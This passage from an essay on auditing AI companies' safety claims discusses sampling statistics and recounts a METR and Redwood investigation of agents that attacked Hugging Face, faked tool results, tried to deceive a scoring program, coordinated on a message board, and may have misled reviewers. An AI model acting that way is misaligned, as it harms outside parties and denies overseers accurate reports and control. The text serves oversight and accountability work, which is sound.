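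If 4 of the 200 files hold a credible serious threat, the estimated rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. A set of 1,000 such files would then hold about 20 serious ones, and plausibly anywhere from 5 to 50. If none of the 200 is serious, the upper limit is about 1.5 per cent by the rule of three, so 1,000 files could still hold as many as 15. Auditors would need to sample about 3,000 files from a large collection to narrow the interval to between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent.

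Reading errors matter a great deal when serious files are rare. If the auditors wrongly classify 1 in 100 harmless files as serious, they should expect about two mistakes among the 200 files, which would be half of the four serious files they found. The extra files from step 3 let them measure this error rate. The clerk removes the company's labels because auditors who know which files the company considered serious will tend to agree with it.

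If a company has already sorted its files by severity, auditors can use its ratings without assuming they are correct. For example, if the company has marked 50 of 10,000 files as severe, the auditors could read all 50 and a random 200 of the other 9,950. If they find 30 serious threats among the 50 and one among the 200, the remaining files probably hold about 50 more, though the confidence interval runs from 1 to roughly 270. The company would then have overrated 20 of the files it marked and overlooked serious threats in others.

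A file can show a credible, serious threat without showing that a catastrophe was averted. If each of the 20 serious files had the 1 in 740 probability calculated for the invented virus case, the expected number of averted catastrophes among the 1,000 files would be about 0.03. The interval of 5 to 50 files gives about 0.007 to 0.07. Sampling greatly reduces the uncertainty about how many dangerous users there were, but the auditors still have to examine each link for the files they find.

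Auditors can't make any of these estimates from hand-picked cases. A company could publish its five most alarming cases just as easily if its files held 5 serious threats or 500, so those cases show only that there were at least five. Asking the company for "representative" cases doesn't help, because the auditors still wouldn't know what chance each file had of being picked. The Hugging Face investigators ran into this problem and found a way to measure it.

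### What METR and Redwood Research could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) is a summary for Redwood Research of its joint investigation with METR. It came out the day after the investigation was published, and the two versions count as one source. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who was working with METR under contract, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

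OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much they were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in their set. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for missed matches, this suggested that the selected transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

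OpenAI responded by inviting the team back for a third visit and supplying nearly 1,200 transcripts, this time covering every run that matched a simple search for the message board. The team took a new random sample of 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced them. From the fuller set, the team also learned that agents had succeeded in faking tool results, which it would have missed if it had stopped at the selected transcripts.

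OpenAI also limited the investigators' access. They could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the activity, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either. They could request data but not take it directly from OpenAI's systems. Their agreement limited them to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the subject an averted-harm claim depends on most.

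OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed at most 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100, and the authors paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not tell whether a blacked-out passage matters.

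Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens, so the team delegated much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the intrusion. The reading agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. Future auditors could reduce this risk by using a model from another developer and reading a random sample of passages themselves.

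Readers disagreed about how independent the investigation was. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader argued that the report should not be called independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more access. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew, while drafting and negotiating, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. Their findings about the agents' behaviour deserve considerable weight because they rest on nearly complete transcripts and an openly described completeness test. They don't discuss OpenAI's safeguards, and this is not an endorsement of them.

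### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen it, and their agreement did not cover checking it. The two accounts differ in three ways that matter to an auditor.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues found that they could already generate the answers and were mostly trying to deceive the scoring program. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) calls the attack an elaborate cover-up. But the explanations overlap. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. An AI model assigned those categories, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect them carefully.

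OpenAI reports that none of the agents' observed attempts to manipulate their tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Yet the transcripts it gave the investigators contained faked results. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use a different log. An auditor could check by comparing the two logs for a few of the 96 affected runs. This matters because OpenAI's monitoring would be much weaker if its monitors had seen the faked results.

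OpenAI gives some evidence for its claim that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident. In a new test, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in production, and an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. The company calls these experiments preliminary. Wijk and colleagues thought the production cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this.

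To check OpenAI's claim, an auditor would need the runs it used, a record of how it chose them, the reviewer's settings and the number of false alarms on ordinary work. The false alarms matter because a reviewer that flags everything would also have flagged the attack. If OpenAI tested only the worst runs, the result would be weak evidence that the reviewer catches agents that behave more subtly.

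The published reports also differ in how much evidence they reproduce. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's version for including essentially none of the models' own reasoning. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the agents' exact instructions and contains no code, while Hugging Face's account includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. The joint report partly fills the gap about instructions by explaining that the agents were to use one specified flaw in each program and would fail if they used any other route.

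### Who has a right to the records

METR gained access because OpenAI invited it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies systematically log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. The proposal would give researchers access to raw records, but companies are free to ignore it.

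In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see an incident while it is happening, before logs expire, but working inside the company does not guarantee them access to its records. A checker should look in the written terms for the evaluators' right to open incident records without asking the team involved, to see incidents from before they arrived, and to tell the public when the company refuses a request. Without such terms, embedded evaluators could face the same limits on dates and questions as Wijk and colleagues did. The company could also withdraw the pledge.

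The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess a developer's compliance, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission could demand raw incident records if it needs them to judge compliance.

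These powers are poorly suited to checking averted-harm claims, however. The Commission investigates whether a developer has met its legal duties, and a company can exaggerate what its safeguards achieved without breaching those duties. The Act's duty to report serious incidents covers events that led to harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer could announce that it had averted a catastrophe without having to file an incident report with the Commission. The Commission must also keep trade secrets confidential, which limits what the public would learn.

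American states have taken up audits too, but an audit requirement may not give auditors access to the files either. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. That might improve the quality of audits, but it would not oblige a developer to open its logs. In any audit statute, including Illinois's SB 315, it matters whether the auditor can choose which files to see. An auditor who only has to confirm that a company followed its own safety policy can do so from the policy, some meeting minutes and a few examples that the company supplies. A duty to keep incident records long enough for auditors to find them would also be useful.

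### Objections to opening the files

**User privacy.** The Hugging Face transcripts recorded the work of AI agents, so they were fairly easy to share. But files on blocked users contain private conversations, and most of those users are probably innocent. Auditors seldom need their names, so the company can replace each identity with a code that stays the same across linked accounts. The auditors can then ask for a name only when a file looks serious and they need to check the person's background. Random sampling also helps, because it exposes 200 people's files rather than 10,000.

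**Hazardous information.** A transcript about growing a virus may contain the help the classifier was meant to block. The company can keep such files in an on-site reading room, on computers with no outside connection, and admit only specialists with security clearance. The other auditors can work from a version without the technical steps. Few people have both the expertise and the clearance, and many of them have worked for the agencies or companies under review, so a panel should include at least one specialist whom the claimant did not suggest.

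Logs can reveal how a company's defences work and which flaws remain open. This justifies a delay until engineers have repaired the flaws, but rarely permanent secrecy. Hugging Face had good reason to fear a second attack, yet it published technical evidence on 29 July, less than two weeks after disclosing the intrusion. OpenAI based many of its redactions on intellectual property, which is a commercial interest, not a security one. A neutral person, such as a retired judge, could decide which redactions are necessary, and the report should give the reason for each. The agreement should also set a deadline, because the Senate Committee had to wait from April to December 2014 to publish its findings while officials argued over redactions.

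**Litigation.** Companies fear that anything they show an auditor will turn up in a lawsuit. The danger is real and can stop an inquiry from getting answers. The Senate Committee interviewed no CIA officers partly because the Justice Department had reopened a criminal investigation in August 2009. In its own response, OpenAI had outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, assist its lawyers, which can make the experts' analysis privileged. American law generally protects what people tell their lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the original logs do not become privileged because a lawyer has read them. An auditor can ask for the logs without the lawyers' analysis. A regulator could also bar plaintiffs from using the auditors' working papers, while leaving them free to seek the original records in court.

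The auditors can then publish what outsiders need while keeping the files private: how many files there were, how they drew the sample, how many they judged serious, what they asked for and did not get, and whether any redaction affects the conclusion. PCLOB did much the same when it read classified case files and published a 238-page report with a central finding that a general reader can understand. If a company refuses all of these arrangements, the auditors should publish the refusal and the company's stated reason.
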